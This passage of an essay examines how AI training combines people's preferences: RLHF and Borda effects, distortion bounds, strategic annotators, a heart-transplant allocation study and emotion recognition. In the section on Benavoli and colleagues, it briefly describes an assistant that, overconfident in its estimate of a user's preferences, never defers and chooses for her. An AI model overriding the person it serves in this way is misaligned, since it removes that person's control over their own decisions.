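The missing information was available before the developer pooled the answers. If Ben and Ann each answered the same question a hundred times, afresh each time, Ben would pick A every time or nearly so, while Ann would pick it about 33 times. Numerical ratings would also help. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if annotators report utilities as numbers and developers fit scores to these by ordinary regression, each score equals the average utility. But using ratings brings back the problem of comparing one person's numbers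 with another's.

When AI training loses information about how strongly people prefer one reply to another, it tends to favour replies that many people find acceptable over replies that a few people love. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with three equally common types of reader who want summaries of different lengths.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader who loves long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
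| Reader who loves short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reader who slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Medium summaries have the lowest total but the highest Borda score. They win 50.3 per cent of comparisons with the other lengths, while short and long summaries each win 49.8 per cent. The lead is tiny, but training with a small λ could amplify it until the chatbot writes nearly all its summaries at medium length.

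Whether this result is bad depends on one's moral view. A medium summary gives every reader something, while a short or long one leaves two readers with nothing, so anyone who puts the worst off first would choose medium. But medium won under the Borda rule because the stronger preferences of readers who love short or long summaries don't count, not because the rule gives priority to the worst off.

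### How much welfare can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how large the loss can get. They define a method's *distortion* as the highest possible average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the highest possible average, and a distortion of 2 means it may achieve only half of it.

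In the model, everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the chance that a person picks A over B is σ(β(*u*(A) − *u*(B))). The higher β is, the more reliably people pick the option they value more. If one reply is worth 1 to someone and the other 0, that person picks the better one 73 per cent of the time when β is 1, and 99.3 per cent when β is 5.

We can see what β does by dividing the residents' ratings by 100 and treating them as utilities. The table gives each option's win rate against a randomly drawn rival.

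| How sharply choices follow utility | Quiet room | Music room | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 5 | 42.8% | 58.2% | 49.0% |
| β = 20 | 50.7% | 47.8% | 51.5% |
| Everyone always picks what they rate higher | 50.0% | 41.7% | 58.3% |

Music, which has the highest total, comes first only when people choose inconsistently. When β is 5, Ben picks music over the workshop 92 per cent of the time, while Cara picks the workshop over music only 62 per cent of the time, so their choices contain some information about who cares more. That information disappears as their choices become more reliable. If β is 20 and training makes the system always give the top-scoring reply, the residents get the workshop, with a total of 130. Music's total is 170, which is 1.31 times as high.

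The worst cases involve a few people who care a lot and many who care a little. Suppose β is 5, and 4.8 per cent of people value one reply at 1 and all others at 0. Everyone else values that reply at 0 and all the others at 0.02. Every reply then wins half its comparisons against every other, so the win rates don't show which reply is the special one, even though its average utility is 0.048, about 2.5 times the 0.019 of the rest. With very many replies, any method will almost certainly miss it.

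Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/4) ÷ (σ(β) − ½)

Under the formula, when β is 5 and a person is nearly indifferent between two replies, an advantage of 0.01 in utility raises a reply's chance of winning by 1.25 percentage points. Averaged over the whole range of advantages from 0 to 1, each 0.01 raises that chance by only 0.49 points. A slight preference can therefore have about 2.5 times as much influence for its size as the strongest possible one.

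*Nash learning from human feedback*, which Munos and colleagues proposed as an alternative to RLHF, never does worse than this limit. It looks for a mixture of replies that wins at least half the time against any other mixture, instead of scoring each reply. If Ann came to like music slightly more than the workshop, for example, the residents' majority votes would form a cycle, and Nash learning would propose each use of the room a third of the time. It limits the loss because its mixture must at least tie with every alternative, including the one with the highest average utility.

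| β | Nash learning's distortion | Upper limit on RLHF's distortion, with no penalty for drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Without a penalty for drifting from the original language model, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of Nash learning's. When β is large, it is also at least about β, or about twice Nash learning's. If the system has to stay close to the original model, Nash learning keeps the same guarantee, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β.

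For example, suppose β is 10 and there are three replies. Nearly everybody values A at 0.1, B at 0 and C at 1, while one person in 1,000 values B at 1 and the others at 0. Almost all the comparisons are with C, which nearly always beats both A and B. B loses slightly less often than A because the one person in 1,000 reliably picks it, so RLHF gives B a higher score. If the original language model hardly ever writes C, the limit on drift stops it from learning to. Training then moves it towards B, even though B's average utility is 0.001 and A's is 0.1.

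This example requires annotators to judge mostly replies that the language model would hardly ever write. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared replies match what the original language model writes. If developers also choose which replies to pair, instead of drawing each one independently, RLHF's distortion may have no upper limit at any given β.

Worst cases don't show how large the losses usually are. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then measured the loss with held-back ratings. For the group that fared worst, the best single mixture of coffees was on average 1.28 times as good as the one Nash learning chose. The ratio fell to 1.08 with a method that could serve different groups different coffees. These losses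 are modest, though four coffees leave less room for conflict than questions about politics or religion.

### The comparisons behind the bounds

Gölz and colleagues compare people when they assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, so their results don't measure lost welfare from choices alone. They point out that their assumption is weaker than the zero-one rule, since nobody has to use the whole range. In the example with β at 5, most people's utilities span only 0.02. But saying that this range is a fiftieth of the minority's is still a unit comparison between the two groups.

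The assumption also rules out a utility monster, because nobody can gain more than 1. This limit on how much one person can matter keeps the bound finite. If utilities could reach 1,000 and choices followed the same formula, a β of 5 would have the effect of a β of 5,000, and the best guarantee would worsen from about 2.5 to 2,500.

Distortion is a ratio, so it also requires a true zero. Adding 0.5 to every utility in the example with β at 5 changes nobody's choices, gains or losses, but it raises the averages to 0.548 and 0.519 and lowers the ratio from 2.5 to 1.06. The absolute loss is still about 0.03. The ratio is therefore meaningful only if a utility of zero means the same for everybody.

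Finally, the model gives everyone the same β. It therefore treats people who choose more consistently as having stronger preferences, much as counting just noticeable differences gives more weight to people with finer perception. Ben might pick music every time because he loves it, or because he is decisive and picks his brand of toothpaste just as reliably. The model would predict the same choices if his utilities were a tenth as large and his β ten times as high.

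### Averaging people's values for heart transplants

Developers can avoid some of these problems by learning each person's preferences separately before combining them. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) did this with 26 volunteers from academic communities to design a system that decides which patient gets a donated heart.

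The volunteers compared imaginary results for the whole American transplant system. In one pair, the second option gave 0.7 more years of life per donated heart and 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list, but 55 fewer transplants a year for patients from deprived areas. The researchers modelled each volunteer's utility as a weighted sum of six outcomes and chose each question based on earlier answers. They needed about 40 questions per person. The fitted weights correctly predicted 76 per cent of the answers to ten further questions.

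Doubling all of someone's weights would not change any of their answers, so the answers don't determine how large the weights are. The researchers therefore scaled each person's six weights so that their squares add up to 1, then averaged the weights across people. Giving everyone the same number of credits in quadratic voting does much the same to their votes.

The researchers say averaging requires a common scale, and that they could instead have made each person's weights add up to 1. The choice of scale can affect the decision. Suppose Ann cares only about survival on the waiting list, while Ben cares equally about survival and about how far hearts have to travel.

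| | Equal length: survival, distance | Weights add up to 1: survival, distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Ben | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Average | 0.85, 0.35 | 0.75, 0.25 |

Suppose a policy improves survival by 0.10 and worsens distance by 0.27, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It lowers average utility by 0.010 if people's weight vectors have equal length, and raises it by 0.0075 if each person's weights add up to 1. Equal length gives more total weight to people who care about several things. Neither method accounts for the possibility that Ann lies awake worrying about the waiting list while Ben has hardly thought about it.

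Wojtowicz and colleagues also represent people's preferences as weights, but they let some people's weights be larger than others' when adding them up. In their model, choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, so more consistent choices are evidence of larger weights. This keeps information that equal scaling loses, as long as consistency reflects how much people care.

Zilberstein and colleagues trained their system on the averaged preferences and tested it in a simulation based on real transplant records from April to December 2019. It achieved 95 per cent of the utility possible for a planner with perfect knowledge of the future, while the current American rules achieved 66 per cent. Both figures were calculated using the volunteers' averaged weights, so the simulation did not test whether those weights are right.

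The advantage of the researchers' system over the current rules barely depends on how they scaled people's preferences. The system did better on five of the six outcomes, including years of life gained per donated heart, which averaged 10.1 compared with 4.5 under the current rules. It did worse only on distance, with hearts travelling an average of 731 miles instead of 610, so any weights that don't put great emphasis on distance would favour it.

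The scaling matters more when the new system is compared with a simple rule that gives each heart to the patient who would gain the most years of life. That rule achieved 92 per cent of the possible utility. It gained slightly more years per heart than the new system, 10.21 against 10.10, but a smaller share of patients from deprived areas got a transplant, 60.8 per cent against 66.2. Someone who cares mostly about years of life could reasonably prefer the simple rule, and how far that person's view moves the average depends on the scale the researchers chose.

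## Proposals for combining preferences in AI systems

If Ben loves a chatbot's reply A and his three housemates slightly prefer reply B, their pooled choices can look like indifference. One remedy is to collect more information from each person. Halpern and colleagues describe three ways to do this, all aimed at the problem of measurement. Developers can ask each annotator for two comparisons instead of one, ask for the best of three replies, or record how long people take to answer.

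### Richer feedback

Two answers from the same person to the same question show how consistent that person is. In the table below, everyone answers the same question twice, afresh each time, and the developer records which answers came from the same person.

| | A both times | One of each | B both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cares which reply they get | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Ben loves A, the others slightly prefer B | 33% | 33% | 33% |
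| A large group whose chances of picking A range evenly from 0 to 100% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The developer can now distinguish Ben's household from one where nobody cares. But the large group still gives the same results as Ben's household, even though the group's gains and losses cancel out and Ben's household would gain from A overall.

The proofs that Halpern and colleagues describe avoid this problem by assuming more about people's preferences, namely that each reply has known features, such as length, and that an annotator's utility is a weighted sum of them. Under some further conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to work out what share of the population has each set of weights. The developer can then maximise total utility, favour the worst off or follow some other rule. But if annotators always pick the reply they rate higher, the developer still has to decide how large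 each person's weights are, as the researchers did for the heart-transplant volunteers.

Asking people to pick the best of three replies can reveal differences that pooled comparisons of two replies miss. Suppose half of all readers prefer shorter summaries and the other half prefer longer ones. In paired comparisons, short, medium and long summaries each beat each of the others half the time. The same happens if all six possible rankings are equally common. But when readers choose from all three lengths at once, nobody picks medium in the first case, while a third of readers pick it in the second. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, under suitable conditions, such choices identify nearly everything about how utilities vary across a population. The choices show only which reply people like best, so any estimate of how much more they like it depends on assumptions about how randomly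 people choose.

Response time is a more direct sign of strength, because people tend to decide faster when they care more. In a standard psychological model, evidence for one option or the other builds up, with some random wobble, until it reaches a threshold and the person answers. The more someone gains from an option, the faster the evidence for it builds up. If we count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the model implies that

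average choice ÷ average time = *v*/*a*

where *v* is the speed at which the evidence builds up and *a* is the threshold.

Suppose Ben's gain from A is 10, each of his housemates loses 0.69, and Ben takes 2 seconds on average to pick A. According to the model, the others take about 9.6 seconds, and their average choice is −0.33. Ben's score is then 0.5 and theirs are about −0.035 each. The scores are proportional to the gains and losses, and their total of about +0.4 correctly favours A.

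This works only if everyone has the same threshold. If Ben were twice as cautious, he would take 4 seconds and his score would halve, even though he cared just as much. A slow reader may also look like someone with a weak preference. Timing people's answers therefore helps to measure how strongly each person prefers something, but comparing the results between people requires an assumption much like List's, that strength of preference affects speed in the same way for everyone.

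These methods also assume that people's preferences stay the same between questions. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2026), by Vijay Keswani and colleagues, tested this by asking more than 400 people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney, and repeating some questions over three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated question between 6 and 20 per cent of the time. Simple models predicted people's choices less accurately when their answers were less stable, and as time passed.

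The Bradley–Terry formula treats a changed answer as a sign of weak preference. If someone's two answers differ 20 per cent of the time, the formula implies that they pick their favourite 89 per cent of the time and that it leads by only about 2.1 on a log-odds scale. But someone who has thought about the question and changed their mind may now hold the opposite view firmly. A third session can help distinguish a lasting change of mind from random variation. The developer must then decide whether the later judgement should replace the earlier one, and more answers won't settle that.

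### Annotators who exaggerate

Richer feedback doesn't stop annotators from lying. Someone who wants a chatbot to share their politics can pick whichever reply favors their views, even if it is a bad reply. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines how much damage this can do and what must be given up to prevent it.

In one model, each annotator's utility is a weighted sum of a reply's features, and the developer wants the highest average utility. Annotators can't choose which replies they see, but they can answer as if they had different weights.

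Suppose Ann and Cara like explanations, Ben hates them, and nobody cares about jokes. The chatbot can give either a full explanation or a short answer with a joke.

| | Weight on explanations | Weight on jokes |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0 |
| Cara | 1 | 0 |
| Ben, if he is honest | −1 | 0 |
| Ben, if he pretends to love jokes | −1 | 5 |

If Ben is honest, the explanation wins by 1 to 0. If he pretends to love jokes, the short answer wins by 5 to 1, which leaves him 1 point better off and Ann and Cara each 1 point worse off. He can get the 5 without writing down a number, just by picking replies with jokes almost every time, because the formula counts a consistent preference as a strong one.

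Kleine Buening and colleagues use a similar trick to prove that one strategic annotator can badly distort the results of an existing method that maximises a cautious estimate of average utility. In the worst case, average utility falls nearly to zero when it could have been close to the highest value possible in the model. The damage comes from a feature nobody cares about, so a developer who looks for suspicious answers only on controversial questions could miss it.

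Making training completely strategy-proof can also serve annotators poorly. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* annotators, any strategy-proof method achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible average utility in the worst case, which is a third with three annotators and 1 per cent with a hundred. More data doesn't help, because the limit follows from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategy-proof method has to follow one annotator's wishes or choose between two fixed replies. Suppose it follows Ben, who values reply A at 1 and reply B at 0.99, while Ann and Cara value A at 0 and B at 1. The chatbot gives A, for a total utility of 1, although B would have produced 2.99. A method that considers only two replies does badly if everyone thinks both are worthless.

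Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for a method that makes lying nearly pointless instead of completely pointless. It has four steps:

1. Estimate each annotator's weights separately from that person's own choices.
2. Work out a range of weights that could plausibly have produced those choices.
3. For each feature, find the median of the annotators' weights, and consider every median that the ranges allow.
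4. Choose the behaviour that does best under the least favourable of those medians.

Exaggeration achieves little because the combined weight is the median. If Ben claims a weight of 5 on jokes, or even 500, the other two weights are 0, so the median is still 0.

Errors in estimating the weights leave a small reward for lying. With high probability, an annotator can gain at most an amount roughly proportional to

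κ√(*d*/*n*)

where *d* is the number of features, *n* is the number of comparisons each annotator makes, and κ is larger if those comparisons cover the system's possible behaviour poorly. Making four times as many comparisons of the same kind halves this limit.

If everyone is honest, the average utility falls short of the best possible by at most roughly

√(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*)

leaving out constants, logarithms and another measure of coverage. The same limit holds if annotators follow any strategy that is best for them whatever the others do. Adding annotators shrinks √(*d*/*k*), because the median gets closer to the average. But it also increases *k*√(*d*/*n*), so a developer with ten times as many annotators needs about 100 times as many comparisons from each of them to keep that part of the loss the same.

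The guarantee also requires that the system can adjust every feature independently. Suppose Cara gives jokes a weight of 2 and Ben still pretends to give them 5. The median for jokes rises from 0 to 2, and the joke beats the explanation. Ben's lie works even though the system uses the median, because the chatbot has only two replies to choose from. If it could also give an explanation with a joke, it would do that, and Ben would have gained nothing. Real replies often combine features that developers can't easily separate. For example, a thorough answer is usually longer.

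The method limits the influence of people who exaggerate, but it also limits the influence of people who honestly report strong preferences. Suppose nine annotators give jokes a weight of −1 and one gives them 20. The total is +11, but the median is −1, so the chatbot avoids jokes even if the 20 is honest. The median can be close to the average if preferences are spread symmetrically, but not when a few people care far more than everyone else.

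Some researchers have instead adapted Clarke and Groves's payments to AI training. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications. Even where they are practical, payments would not establish how much money is worth to each person.

### Separate models for separate people

A chatbot can give each reader summaries of the length they like best. In the example of the three readers, this produces a total of 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, while the best single length produces 4. One reader's gain doesn't make another worse off, so the developer doesn't need to compare their gains.

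Halpern and colleagues describe several ways to account for differences in people's preferences. Developers can group annotators by demographics or by patterns in their choices, and train a reward model for each group. They can also train a small set of reward models that together reproduce the overall split in people's choices, without first assigning people to groups. For individuals, they can estimate how to weight a few shared reward models for each user, which may take only a handful of that user's choices. Some researchers want limits on personalisation because they worry that a chatbot tailored to a user's existing views will reinforce them and narrow what the user reads.

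Personalisation doesn't help when everyone has to live with the same decision. If Ann, Ben and Cara each had an assistant that knew exactly what they wanted, Ann's would recommend the quiet room, Ben's the music room and Cara's the workshop, but the house would still have only one spare room. Nor does personalisation help with a hospital's rule for allocating hearts. Even a private reply can affect other people, for example if Ben's assistant helps him write a misleading letter to the landlord about Ann.

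Halpern and colleagues mention that a system with several reward models can show people a range of answers, look for a statement they all accept, or pick a model at random. Random choice is useful for creative writing, where thousands of users each get something different, but for the spare room it amounts to drawing a name at random.

A method called MaxMin-RLHF instead aims for one output that is as good as possible for the worst-off group. This brings back the problem of comparison, because separately trained reward models have no shared zero. Suppose one group's model scores replies A and B at 3 and 1, and another group's scores them at 2 and 4. The lowest score is 2 for A and 1 for B, so A wins. Adding 5 to both of the first group's scores changes none of the choices its model predicts, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the differences between scores. But the lowest scores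 are now 2 for A and 4 for B, so B wins. The developer has to decide which zero is fair before the method can identify the worst-off group. Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that annotators can gain by misreporting under this method.

### Leaving comparisons open

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) argued that AI systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives should be able to treat some outcomes as neither better than, worse than nor equal to others. He thought Arrow's theorem might not be a problem for AI systems, partly because they might be able to compare people's preferences. He was more worried by population ethics, where philosophers have proved that no complete ranking of possible populations can satisfy certain principles that many people find compelling.

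Eckersley's proof applies to any set of principles that would make a ranking run in a circle. The residents' majority votes do this if Ann comes to like music slightly more than the workshop. The residents would then have to leave at least two of the three pairs unranked. If they left only music and the workshop unranked, the ranking would still imply that the workshop is better than music, because the workshop beats the quiet room and the quiet room beats music.

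A system could instead give each comparison a probability. Eckersley proves that if *n* principles form a circle, at least one of them must have at least a 1/*n* chance of being violated. With three principles, the best the system can do is give each comparison a two-thirds chance of being right.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) applies a related idea to conflicts within one person. Most preference data for AI training come from forced choices, so annotators can't say that two replies are incomparable. Ann, for example, finds music comforting but gets a headache from it, and has no settled rate for trading one against the other. If she must choose between music and quiet every evening, she may keep changing her answer because she gives comfort more weight on some evenings than on others. An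 AI system that assumes she has one fixed utility will treat these changes as mistakes.

That conclusion can affect whether the system lets Ann decide. In Benavoli and colleagues' model, an assistant can act, do nothing or defer to the person it serves. If it treats its estimate of Ann's preferences as certain and predicts that she will often choose wrongly, it never defers, because it calculates that choosing for her will turn out better. In 1,000 simulations, an assistant that learned from 30 noisy choices but did not track its uncertainty never deferred either. If Ann can say that two options are incomparable and is otherwise rational, no action is clearly better for the assistant than deferring to her.

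The model also gives Ann no reason to lie, because the assistant's only goal is to serve her. When an assistant serves several people who want different things, they may have a reason to lie. We could treat Ann's, Ben's and Cara's utilities as competing utilities in one mind, and let the assistant prefer an option only if it is better for all of them. But it then couldn't rank any of the three uses of the room above another, for the same reason that the Pareto principle can't.

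Benavoli and colleagues write that the assistant takes no action when its options are incomparable. Eckersley lists alternatives, such as asking for human supervision, choosing at random, treating the options as equal, or looking for a clearly better one, and considers none ideal. Doing nothing may be sensible if waiting does little harm, but it can be the worst choice. If the spare room stays locked until the assistant finds a clear winner, Ann, Ben and Cara all lose. Treating unranked options as equal is risky because a trivial improvement to one of them, such as a nicer lampshade in the quiet room, would then settle a serious disagreement.

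The system should probably begin by discarding any option that is worse than another on every reasonable set of comparisons. If it can rule out the workshop but not music or quiet, it should say so. It can then look for a new option that everyone prefers, such as a soundproofed music room, or for evidence that would narrow the range of comparisons. If neither search succeeds, the people affected should decide, or the system should use a method they agreed on in advance, such as a coin toss or taking turns. If it must act before they can decide, it should favour choices they can reverse.

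The system also needs to keep a record of the options it has turned down. Suppose it can't rank the music room against the quiet room, whether or not the music room has a broken window. It could replace the music room with the quiet room, then replace the quiet room with a music room that has a broken window. The system can't rank the options in either swap, but the residents end up with a worse room than they had. A rule against choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down prevents this.

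### Norms and fair claims

Some researchers think that AI systems should not aim to satisfy preferences at all. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a system should instead follow standards suited to its social role, negotiated by the people it affects. By this account, a general-purpose assistant should act as a good assistant would. It should not claim to be certain what a person wants, should admit that some choices are hard, and should let people's values develop without manipulating them. It may also refuse to help someone harm others.

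Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already do something like this without calling it that. Annotators in RLHF often judge whether a reply is helpful, truthful or harmless, not whether they personally enjoy it, and the two judgments can differ. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine that most users would say they'd enjoy a chatbot that could produce copyrighted short stories, but might answer differently if asked whether such a chatbot should exist, all things considered. Adding up users' answers about enjoyment therefore doesn't settle whether it should exist.

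Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, add that preferences don't show why people choose what they do. Someone who puts work before family may be ambitious or giving in to social pressure, and the choices could look the same either way. They want AI systems to use structured descriptions of people's values that separate lasting values from habits and addictions and include the reasons behind those values. They say this approach is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

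Role-based standards can reduce all three difficulties. Checking whether a chatbot gave Ann the correct dose of a medicine doesn't require measuring her feelings, comparing them with Ben's or trusting her report of them. But somebody must still rank people's claims when they conflict. A good assistant to all three residents should be honest, respectful and fair, but it can be all of these and still not know whether Ben's wish to drum is more important than Ann's wish for quiet. Even applying the standard of harmlessness requires a ranking when a joke would delight many readers and hurt one.

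Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that it is much less clear what it means to assist several people with conflicting values than to assist one. They propose looking for standards that everyone can agree to. This respects people's right to take part, but the result may depend on what happens if they fail to agree. When Cara enjoyed the locked room, she could hold out for the workshop because she had the least to lose without an agreement.

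In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), the philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling treat alignment as a matter of dealing fairly with people's claims. They argue that following a user's intentions, or being helpful, honest and harmless, gives too little guidance when a system affects several parties, and that neither target can be justified in terms that people with different values could accept. They propose aligning AI systems with principles that come from a fair process.

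Gabriel and Keeling's proposal is a good answer to the question of who should decide, but participants must still compare claims to decide which are more urgent. If they ask how much each person would suffer, they face the difficulties the developer was trying to avoid. If they use objective standards, someone has to defend their ranking of health, privacy, worship and entertainment. A defender can reply that people may owe respect to the result of a fair process even when it ranks some claims wrongly, just as they can accept losing an election. That gives people a reason to comply with the ranking, but it doesn't show that the ranking reflects how strongly anyone feels.

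### Inferring feelings from words, faces and bodies

AI systems could also try to detect feelings without asking about them. A chatbot might estimate distress from a user's words, and a camera or wristband might add data on facial expressions or heart rate. This could reveal how strongly people feel during ordinary use. It could also help people who can't report their pain, such as babies or adults with severe dementia, and catch some false reports.

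Outward signs are often unreliable evidence of feelings. A 2019 review of research on facial expressions by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues found that people scowl less than a third of the time when they are angry, and that they also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. Developers can try to improve accuracy by training on more data, but somebody has to label it. A system trained on people's own ratings learns to predict how they report their feelings, while one trained on observers' labels may learn the observers' prejudices, such as the belief that some groups feel less pain.

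Suppose a system predicts ratings very well and estimates that music would give Ben 95 points of pleasure and the workshop would give Cara 60. Ben may feel more, or he may use more exclamation marks. Data on how each usually writes could correct for that habit. But comparing their feelings still requires assuming that feelings affect words, expressions and heartbeats in the same way in everyone. Neither the system nor List's ideal scanner could test that assumption.

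People would also change their behaviour once these readings affected decisions. If the residents' assistant gave more weight to whoever sounded more upset, Ann could start sounding upset. Heart rate is harder to fake than a message, but someone can raise it by running up the stairs.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. For example, an employer may not use webcams to infer which employees resent a new rota. The Act cites the weak scientific basis of emotion recognition, differences in how cultures and individuals express emotion, and the imbalance of power in these settings.

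The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices or typing rhythm, but not from the content of written text alone, according to guidelines from the European Commission. The Act distinguishes emotions from physical states such as pain and fatigue, so it does not count a system that only detects pain as an emotion recognition system. Outside work and education, the Act generally allows emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk and requires those who use it to tell the people exposed to it.
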